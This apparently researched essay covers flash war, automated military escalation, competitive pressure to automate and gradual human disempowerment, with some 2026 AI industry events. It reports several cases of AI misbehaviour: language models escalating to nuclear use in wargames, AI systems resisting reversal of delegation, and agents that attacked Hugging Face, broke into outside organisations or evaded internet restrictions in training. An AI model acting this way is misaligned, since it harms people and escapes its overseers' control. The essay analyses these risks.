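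Engineers would probably see the danger in a rule as crude as this one. Burgess Laird describes a subtler danger in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A government might scale back its attacks to signal restraint and make room for talks, but weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity could respond to the lull by advancing. Laird also thinks the mere presence of such weapons could push people to escalate, because leaders who fear losing a war fought at machine speed have a reason to strike first.

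### Where markets and battlefields differ

The comparison with markets holds for some features of war much better than for others.

| Feature | Stock markets | War | Effect on the danger in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Trades take microseconds | Cyberattacks can be almost instant, but missiles take minutes and ships take days | Mostly lower |
| Coupling | Traders link prices across markets | Forces are spread out but may share radars and command networks | Depends on the forces |
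| Hidden strategies | Traders hide their plans, but exchanges record every trade | Each side hides its plans and its records | Higher |
| Referee | An exchange can halt trading | Nobody can halt both sides | Higher |
| Reversibility | Exchanges can cancel trades | Nobody can undo deaths | Higher |
| Physical limits | The same contracts can change hands all day | Weapons run out of fuel, range and ammunition | Lower |

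The best reason to expect a war to escalate more slowly than a market crashes is that physical weapons take time to travel. According to one reader's notes on his book *Army of None*, Scharre places exchanges of physical weapons "closer to human time" than electronic warfare. A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. But the flight time mostly helps the side under attack, because a side that fired by mistake usually can't call the missile back.

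Ammunition limits ended the exchange in the strait. They would help much less in a nuclear war, since even a small part of a large arsenal could destroy a country's main cities.

Coupling depends on how states arrange their forces. Two batteries in a remote strait might fire everything they have without affecting anything else. In Laird's more worrying example, NATO uses automated swarms to attack air defences in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, to help expel a Russian invasion force. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same defences and command networks, so the Russian government might mistake the conventional attack for the start of an attempt to disarm it.

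Investigators took months to explain the 2010 flash crash, even with complete trading records. After a clash between automated navies, each side would have its own half of the record and reasons to keep it secret. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania adds that trading programs work under structured constraints, whereas military systems operate in unstructured surroundings against opponents trying to defeat them. It concludes that a flash war could start even faster than a flash crash. This seems plausible for cyberattacks but not for ships, because unpredictable surroundings make an exchange of fire harder to foresee but don't speed up the missiles.

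The most serious difference is that war has no referee. In May 2010 a single exchange could pause all E-mini trading, and stock exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme share trades. If two armed forces stop shooting, each has to trust the other to stop as well, and the deaths, which cannot be undone, remain a reason to keep fighting.

War also has a stabilising feature that markets lack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on the nuclear balance will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that is sure its missile submarines would survive can wait to find out what happened, whereas a trader who waits during a crash usually gets a worse price.

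Because of these differences, an accidental war is less likely than a market crash to run its course in seconds, but would be much worse if it did. The analogy is strongest for cyber operations and opposing short-range defences, and weakest for large movements of ships and troops.

### Lindsay's argument about judgement

The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that war can be automated to the extent that hyperwar requires. He and the economist Avi Goldfarb make the case in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), where they treat AI as a way to make prediction easier. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, such as whether a shape on a radar screen is a missile. An organisation also needs good data to predict from, and it needs judgement, meaning a decision about which outcomes it wants and what it will risk for them. As prediction becomes easier, data and judgement become more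 valuable.

War is short of reliable data and clear goals. Enemies hide, deceive and change their methods, so past data may mislead, and commanders often disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to do well at routine tasks with plentiful data and clear goals, such as some logistics, and badly at command. They think armies that adopt AI will depend more on people and institutions, and that their wars may become longer and more confused instead of faster.

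Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is strong against the idea that machines will soon direct whole wars, but it has limited force against flash war. Shooting down a missile has a fairly clear goal and usable data, which make it suitable for automation under their theory. Two governments could leave all strategy to humans and still automate the batteries in the strait.

Armies will also use automation for tasks it does not do well. The US Army, for example, used Patriot's automatic mode in Iraq, where it was poorly suited to the situation. Lindsay could fairly answer that such failures confirm how much judgement armies still need, but this need does not ensure that armies will exercise judgement in time.

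A simpler objection is that nobody has documented a war that began this way. That is only weak reassurance, because few rivals have yet placed automated weapons opposite each other with permission to return fire.

### Petrov and the value of delay

The usual example of what a slow human can contribute is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who monitored the computers that searched satellite data for American missile launches. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), a siren sounded just after midnight on 26 September 1983 and the word "Launch" appeared on his screen. The system went on to report five missiles.

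Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, did not trust the new system, and had no confirmation of the launches from ground radar. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as missile exhaust.

The supposed missiles' long flight time gave Petrov a few minutes to compare the alarm with other evidence. He also drew on a belief about how a nuclear war would start, which nobody had built into the satellite system. An automatic system might have responded before either could affect the decision. But Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too, so nobody can be certain that he prevented a war. Petrov thought that another officer on duty that night might have passed the alarm on as real, so the safeguard depended on his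 judgment as well as on the delay.

Delay also helped in March 2022, when India accidentally launched a cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan, another nuclear power, without killing anyone. Pakistan protested but did not fire back, and India admitted the mistake two days later. Under the rule from the strait, Pakistan would have fired two missiles in return before anyone asked what had happened.

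People can also use the time to confirm a mistake instead of correcting it. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet officers ordered a fighter pilot to shoot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace. All 269 people on board died. Soviet forces had been following the airliner, with interruptions, for about two hours.

### Wargames with automated forces and language models

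Researchers have no real cases to study, so they have turned to *wargames*, exercises in which players make the decisions in an imaginary conflict. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the American research institute RAND ran a wargame with AI-enabled and autonomous forces. Players could set how much autonomy their systems had, and they signaled resolve by increasing it. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which a side intends its action but not the escalation that follows.

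The RAND game is directly relevant to flash war because people were in command and automated forces moved faster than they did. But it was a single game, and RAND calls the study exploratory. The designers had to decide in advance how the machines would behave, so the escalation partly reflects their assumptions. The players' use of autonomy as a signal depends less on those assumptions. This result is troubling because such signaling gives governments a reason to remove people from decisions at the tensest moment of a crisis.

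Later researchers let AI models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models as national decision-makers. All of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London ran a more elaborate test in which newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

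Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and both sides chose simultaneously. A nuclear-level action also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that took the action was told it was an accident.

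The results were alarming:

- **Battlefield nuclear weapons:** by Payne's count, at least one side used them in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.
- **Concessions:** no model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.
- **Deterrence:** opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.
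- **All-out nuclear war:** this happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, according to the main text, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and the accident rule raised it, although several footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices.

The first figure may be slightly too high. It appears to include every action that scored at least 450 on Payne's severity scale, where all-out war scored 1,000, and one of those actions was only a threat.

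GPT-5.2 changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it crossed the threshold for battlefield nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won. In games with a set final turn, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75% of them. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one test may be dangerous in another. He also notes that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways, so he cannot attribute the whole change to time pressure.

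The rules probably account for much of the escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a player could lose much of its army and still win. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and ambitious, and some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again.

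League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got quite different results with other rules. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after League and Dawson gave one side more nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when the analysts explicitly told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

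League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they don't know whether the goals or the freedom to invent moves caused their results to differ from Payne's. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times while varying those two features separately. Repeating Payne's games would not settle the question. If his 21 games were a random sample, the true rate of nuclear use would probably be at least 76%, and more games would narrow that range. But they would use the same models and rules, so any bias would remain.

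There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the results to real commands. The models had no citizens to lose, and no generals or allies argued with them. They may also repeat history instead of reasoning, as when the AI players in League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames always had France invade Russia in 1812, whatever was happening in the game. Payne set deadlines in turns instead of clock time, and neither side acted while the other was thinking, so his games provide almost no evidence about escalation happening too fast for commanders to control. They are better evidence about the advice a leader might get from a language model in a crisis. But newer models have since replaced the ones he tested, and Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

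### Military equivalents of circuit breakers

Market circuit breakers stop trading first, and people then diagnose the problem. Hotlines between governments help leaders diagnose an incident but do not stop anything by themselves.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had added to the danger of the Cuban missile crisis. In the strait, a hotline would be useless for the first two minutes but could be very valuable afterwards, when North needs to explain that a sensor failed and both governments are deciding what to do with the rest of their forces. A hotline only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

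Limits on autonomous response come closer to a true circuit breaker. Suppose North's battery may fire only four missiles before an officer has to approve more. North fires one, South two, North its remaining three and South six, and then North's battery waits for approval. The exchange stops at 12 missiles instead of 48, and North didn't need South's agreement. The drawback is that South might attack harder if it learned of the limit. North could reduce that risk by exempting missiles that only shoot down other missiles, so it could keep defending itself without adding to the escalation.

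Such limits are hard to put in a treaty, because inspectors can't easily see a setting in another country's software and its owner could change it in seconds. The players in RAND's game also had a reason to loosen their limits during a crisis, when limits are most useful. Rules about visible behaviour are easier to check. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed, among other things, not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and each could see whether the other complied. Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It would have to specify what such a system may do near another country's forces, such as how close it may come, but neither side would have to reveal its code.

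The best-known understanding between the United States and China is narrower. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up anything it was known to want, and the statement included no means of verification, though it made an automatic launch system more awkward for either government to defend in public. The statement does not cover conventional weapons like the batteries in the strait, or limit how much of the warning that reaches a leader may come from machines. A government could replace Petrov, whose job was to assess a warning, with software and still comply with the statement if its president made the launch decision.

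## Why competition pushes people to hand over decisions

An agreement like the one between Biden and Xi is much harder to reach when each side expects to gain by automating while the other holds back. Even people who understand the danger and would welcome a limit on everyone may then hand over decisions to automated systems.

### Two lenders and a loan officer

Suppose two online lenders compete for the same borrowers. Each can either keep a loan officer who reads every application or let software approve loans in seconds. If both keep their loan officers, each earns $10 million a year.

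If only one of two lenders automates, it takes $6 million of business from its rival, because borrowers like a quick answer. But the software sometimes makes a large batch of bad loans before anyone notices. These mistakes cost the automated lender an average of $2 million a year, and they cost its rival the same amount because investors become nervous about both.

The table gives A's profit and then B's, in millions of dollars.

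| | B restrains itself | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **A automates** | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

Both lenders would rather earn $10 million each than $6 million each. But whatever B does, A earns $4 million more by automating ($14 million instead of $10 million if B doesn't automate, or $6 million instead of $2 million if B does). The same is true for B, so both automate and earn $6 million each instead of $10 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is one cause of what *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a coordination failure, where people do not act together even though they all agree on the problem.

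Let m be the business a lender wins by automating, c the cost of its own mistakes to itself, and s the cost of those mistakes to its rival. Automating changes its profit by

m − c,

whatever the rival does. The harm to the rival, s, isn't in the formula. A manager may know exactly how dangerous the software is and still automate, because holding back would not protect her company from her rival's mistakes.

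Much automation poses no such dilemma. If the software were good enough that both lenders earned $12 million by using it, they would have no reason to want a ban. The model applies only where competitors are worse off if they all automate, and people often disagree about whether that is the case.

### What makes restraint stable

Now suppose a lender's own mistakes cost it $7 million a year instead of $2 million, perhaps because courts award large damages or customers leave after a scandal.

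| | B restrains itself | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 2, 9 |
| **A automates** | 9, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each lender now does better by keeping its loan officer, whatever the other does. But the penalty has to be larger than the harm the software does. In the original example, each lender's software did $4 million of damage in all and won the lender $6 million of business. Charging the lender the full $4 million would still leave it $2 million better off, so the penalty has to exceed $6 million.

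Verification can produce the same result. Suppose the lenders sign a contract to keep their loan officers, with a $10 million fine for breaking it, and an inspector catches half of all breaches. The expected fine is then $5 million, which gives the figures in the second table. If the inspector caught fewer than 40% of breaches, lenders would profit from breaking the contract. An inspector can easily check whether a lender employs loan officers, but it is much harder to check how carefully the officers read.

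Lenders who compete year after year can also enforce restraint themselves. Each keeps its loan officer as long as the other does, and if either automates, both do so from then on. Let δ be how much a lender values a dollar of next year's profit compared with a dollar today. Cheating brings in an extra $4 million until the rival notices, and then costs $4 million every year afterwards. If the rival takes k years to notice, restraint is stable when

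δ^k ≥ ½.

With δ = 0.8, the lenders' agreement holds if the delay is three years but not if it is four. The threat also weakens if a single successful breach would win the whole market, because a lender driven out of business can't retaliate. Companies or states that expect a decisive prize therefore have less to fear from breaking an agreement.

Larger groups have a harder time keeping an agreement. If ten competitors each have an independent 95% chance of keeping their word, the chance that all ten will is only about 60%.

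### The race for speed in financial markets

The best measurements of such a race come from trading. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines two investments that track the S&P 500, the E-mini in Chicago and an exchange-traded fund in and around New York. Their prices are almost perfectly correlated over an hour but barely correlated over a millisecond. When the E-mini price jumps, whoever reacts first can buy the fund at its old price and sell E-minis at the new one, for a nearly riskless profit.

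The median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the median profit from each one stayed about the same. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one pair of investments offered about 800 opportunities a day, worth roughly $75 million a year. The total depended mainly on how volatile prices were, so competition determined who got the money without reducing the amount.

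Trading firms spent heavily on faster connections to keep up with their rivals. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and the New York area that cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. The cable reportedly cost $300 million, and microwave links were soon faster. Suppose ten equally fast firms share $75 million in trading profits, and each spends $5 million on a better link. They are still equally fast and still share $75 million, but together they have spent $50 million.

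These figures are better evidence of a wasteful race than of lost human control. Even 97 milliseconds is too short for a person to react, so traders had already handed these decisions to software before the measurements began. The figures do suggest that such a race need not stop by itself, because the reward for being first didn't shrink. In a later study of the London Stock Exchange, Budish and two other economists found that by 2015 winners typically beat losers by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

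Budish and colleagues propose changing the rules so that speed is worth less. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, so the first to arrive wins, however small its lead. The exchange would instead collect orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all in one auction at a single price. A trader who is 0.1 milliseconds faster than the others would have an advantage only when news arrived in the last 0.1 milliseconds of an interval, about one time in a thousand. If several traders saw the news in time, they would have to compete on price, which would pass most of the profit to the person on the other side of the trade.

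In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that batch auctions should make mini flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be available to absorb a large sale. In terms of the lenders, the auctions reduce m, so nobody has to be trusted to hold back.

Exchanges have had little reason to replace continuous trading with frequent auctions, because they earn money by selling fast connections and data to firms that compete on speed. An exchange that switched alone might also lose those firms' business. Some European trading venues run frequent auctions alongside ordinary trading, but Taiwan's stock exchange replaced its auctions, held every few seconds, with continuous trading in March 2020. A regulator could require every exchange to switch at once, as regulators did with circuit breakers.

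### Scenarios for a whole economy

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to society in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first part of his scenario concerns goals that are easy to measure. A company can try thousands of ways to persuade people to buy its product and keep whatever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping people decide whether they need it, because nobody can quickly measure success. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to serve measurable goals much better than the goals people really care about. A police force, for example, can lower reported crime either by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them.

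For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems become more complex, correcting them becomes too difficult for people, so they automate that too, and the new system is also built to optimize something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because at first they really would be getting richer. Christiano expects that some states may try to stop the process but will "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

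In 2021 Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP why mass delegation would be hard to undo. He imagined people handing their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done. The AI employees would also be able to prevent a reversal, and would probably want to.

Andrew Critch, a co-author of *TASRA*, told a more detailed story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). It begins with software that gives managers good advice and soon manages their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing start to trade mainly with one another, faster than banks and regulators can follow, until this "production web" no longer needs anything from companies run by people.

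Goods become cheap and plentiful, so nobody can easily show a court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people agree that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and other things people need to survive, the factories are too well defended and too necessary for daily life to shut down.

Critch tells the story in three versions, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. If he is right, fixing or closing a single company would achieve little, because a competitor would take its place.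 He recommends reducing the competitive pressure itself.

The weakest step in this story is the one from automated companies to ruined farmland. Christiano asked Critch why an AI system that really did what shareholders wanted would destroy the water they drink. Companies can compete hard and still spend the proceeds on people. He also thought looking after people would cost little in the long run. A rough calculation supports him. If most of the economy reinvested 99% of its income and one group reinvested only 95%, that group would still have about two-thirds of its original share after the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

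Critch replied that the danger comes earlier, while companies are racing. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly meets with its board to check its decisions. The board finds that the meetings slow the company down, so it tells the chief executive to stop holding them, despite a warning that the chief executive's decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. Boards face the same dilemma as the lenders. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree to. The two men differ mainly over how large an advantage a company would gain by consulting people less, and nobody has measured that advantage for companies run largely by AI.

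### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that does not depend on automated companies pursuing strange goals. It argues that large institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have always needed people to do their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

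| | What it needs from people | How automation could remove the need | How the loss could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Workers, who then spend their wages | AI does the work, and its owners receive the income | Companies use their profits to influence laws and opinion |
| **Culture** | People who create, pass on and adopt ideas | AI systems write, recommend and increasingly "read" | Voters find it harder to judge policies and organise |
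| **State** | Taxpayers, soldiers and officials | AI profits pay the taxes, and machines do the policing and paperwork | The government controls the payments that people live on |

Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Businesses make things that people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%. Workers then earn 100 instead of 60, but they direct only a tenth of the economy's income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

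Competition is only one of the pressures in this account. Employers who hire people must follow wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions, while few comparable rules apply to AI. Firms and students may also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which helps make the expectation come true even before the machines can do the work. Labour-market data can help test the economic part of this account, but they are much less informative about political influence.

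Culture also depends on people. An idea that badly harmed its believers used to die out with them, or at least lose ground to better ideas from other communities. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, an idea can survive without healthy believers. AI systems can also test variations of an idea much faster than people can learn to resist the harmful ones.

Governments depend on people for force as well as money. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator has to keep them reasonably content. Machines would remove that limit and make protests easier to predict and suppress. Kulveit and colleagues offer "rentier states" as a historical comparison. These states live on income such as oil revenue, so they need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them.

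Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another, so using one institution to repair another may just move the problem. If AI replaces most workers, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens would then rely for their income on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

They propose measuring the process, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They would also limit AI's role in important decisions, tax its revenue, and give people AI representatives that argue for their interests. They regard the limits as mostly temporary, because the more money a rule costs, the more there is to gain by evading it. They also say that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, which they think could end in a permanent loss of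 human influence, and possibly in extinction.

The historical evidence for this is mixed. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy with high taxes and good public services, probably in part because its institutions were already strong. Political scientists still disagree about how much oil weakens democracy elsewhere. Pensioners also fit the theory poorly, since they do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet many governments spend more on them than on any other group, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that a society in which almost nobody works would be different.

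Others doubt that institutions serve ordinary people very well today. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and, after controlling for the views of the wealthy and organised interests, found that average citizens had little influence of their own. Other researchers replied that average and wealthy Americans usually want the same policies, so average citizens often get their way anyway. If Gilens and Page are right, elections protect ordinary people less than they seem to, and it would matter more if institutions stopped needing those people.

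### Whether people could stop the process

People who see their influence slipping could use AI to protect it. In the discussion below Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that a slow drift away from human control would be unstable. People with AI even fairly well aligned with their wishes would quickly use it to build better AI and to undo harms such as manipulative social media. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose almost all control. Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

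Shulman's argument works best for people who own or control capable AI. A shareholder could have an AI adviser read every contract her company signs, and a voter could have one explain each bill. But if a company gains by ignoring its shareholders' advisers, better advice won't remove its incentive to ignore them. Christiano also worried that advisers might manipulate investors into thinking they were having an effect.

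Ownership may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Even if today's owners did keep control, everyone else might lose it, leaving perhaps a few thousand people in charge.

Bad automation can also expose a company to liability and drive away customers. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks later, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. The incident cost Cruise more than the business it could have won by continuing. Its rival Waymo, which had a better record, kept operating, so competition rewarded caution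 in this case.

The Cruise accident had an identifiable victim and company, and a regulator that could revoke a permit. Liability is much weaker against harm that builds up slowly across thousands of companies, none of which does much damage alone. In Critch's story, customers are happy with the low prices, and in Christiano's, companies have learned to keep customers happy. Liability could therefore prevent many dangerous uses of AI but still do little about gradual disempowerment.

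States could pass rules that bind every competitor, and have sometimes done so across borders. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led to the end of most production of ozone-depleting chemicals. It restricted trade with countries that didn't join, so they gained less by staying out. But only a few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were available. Governments would find it harder to count the decisions that companies delegate to AI, and the benefits of AI are much larger than those of a better refrigerant.

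Kulveit answered some of these objections in a February 2025 essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He compared them to a shell game because people who worry about the economy expect the state to fix it, while people who worry about the state expect culture or voters to fix it. This is a fair warning against assuming that some other institution will cope, but it does not prove that all of them will fail together. Cruise and the Montreal Protocol are evidence that some can cope.

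*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. If wars, accidents, public anger or deliberate pauses interrupt that progress, institutions may have time to adapt. Several AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, which makes that year a useful test.

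### Competition and restraint in 2026

In January the Pentagon adopted a strategy to make the American armed forces "AI-first". The Pentagon aimed to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and considered moving too slowly a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. A military that sees falling behind its rivals as the greater risk will automate whether or not it trusts the technology.

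In a policy change that took effect on 24 February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about the safeguards its models need. Semafor reported that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. His reasoning closely matches that of a lender in the first table, who bears the cost of restraint and is still harmed by the rival's mistakes.

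Later that week Anthropic did hold to a limit that cost it business, refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI said its agreement included similar limits, so the change of supplier may not have removed them. But other companies could see that they might lose business if they refused a powerful customer.

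Two cases from the summer suggest that companies will sometimes slow down despite competition. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The training was meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI later said that it had also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models broke into three outside organisations during tests.

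In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses suggest that companies can show restraint even under competition. They fit the second table better, in which a company loses more from its own accidents than it gains by continuing. The Hugging Face attack led a US senator to open an investigation of OpenAI. The company also had an interest in fixing the problem because an agent that ignores its limits is a poor product.

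Most of the pauses were also short and partial. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest training run resumed, and Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September. The two companies' summer restrictions seem to have overlapped, so neither gave the other much of a lead, and nobody knows how long either would have waited alone. OpenAI probably gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1, because Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after the report.

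Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to make restraint depend less on accidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit the evaluators, who would not slow anyone down by themselves but could do the job of the lenders' inspector if the companies later agreed to slow down.

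Such an agreement would need more than two members. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company, Meta, had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". If only Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, they would again face the lenders' original problem, with Meta, Google and Chinese developers as the rivals.

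## What the evidence on automation and jobs shows

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need workers, so a fall in employment might seem to measure a loss of human control. The connection is looser than that. Automation could weaken oversight through the labour market in three separate ways:

- **Knowledge:** people leave a kind of work, and too few remain who understand it well enough to notice a machine's mistakes.
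- **Training:** firms stop hiring beginners, who then never get the practice that would make them competent supervisors.
- **Refusal:** employers need workers less, so workers can no longer stop something they think is wrong by declining to do it.

The total number of jobs is a poor guide to how much expertise or control people lose to automation, because automation also creates work. A law firm that keeps its partners but hires no trainees has plenty of people to check a contract today, but may have very few in 2050. A warehouse that replaces its pickers with robots loses little knowledge that its managers don't already have, but its staff can no longer shut it down by walking out.

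### How automation removes and creates work

Much current research uses a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. *Displacement* happens when machines take over tasks that workers used to do, whether or not total employment falls. By itself, displacement reduces the demand for labour. But automation also makes production cheaper, so firms sell more and need more people for the tasks that machines don't do. Over time, people also take up tasks that did not exist before.

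In a simplified version where every task earns the same share of output, total pay is

W = Y × h / n,

where Y is output, h is the number of tasks that people do and n is the number of all tasks. Suppose an industry produces $100 million a year with ten tasks, people do eight of them, and each worker earns $80,000.

| | Tasks done by people | Output | Total pay | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 8 of 10 | $100m | $80m | 1,000 |
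| Machines take over two tasks | 6 of 10 | $100m | $60m | 750 |
| Lower costs raise output | 6 of 10 | $110m | $66m | 825 |
| People take up two new tasks | 8 of 12 | $120m | $80m | 1,000 |

Without the new tasks, output would have to rise by a third to restore the lost jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that displace workers but raise productivity only a little, which makes them especially bad for employment.

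The industry ends up with as many jobs as it had at the start, but people no longer do the two automated tasks. They may keep their knowledge of those tasks if their new work includes checking what the machines do, but probably not if it is in sales.

New tasks can also be slow to appear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. If so, early data would make AI look worse for employment than it turns out to be. Some new work does arrive quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

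### Industrial robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the model on American factories by comparing local labour markets whose industries were adopting robots quickly, such as carmaking, with markets whose industries were not. In their working paper, they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers cut the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. The areas most exposed to robots after 1990 had followed similar trends to other areas before then, which makes it less likely that an existing decline explains the losses.

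In the published version of their paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each additional robot per thousand workers lowers the employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs, or less than 0.3% of American employment. Losses were greater in the areas that had the robots. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), which is based on the working paper, gives a local loss of 5.6 workers per robot. The national loss is smaller because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods, but Acemoglu and Restrepo cautioned that it is hard to measure.

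Studies from other countries have found smaller or even opposite effects. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that robots raised productivity across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 without significantly reducing total employment. In Japan, Daisuke Adachi and colleagues found that employment rose as robots became cheaper. French firms that bought robots added workers, but their competitors lost more, so studies that look only at firms with robots can overstate robots' benefit to employment.

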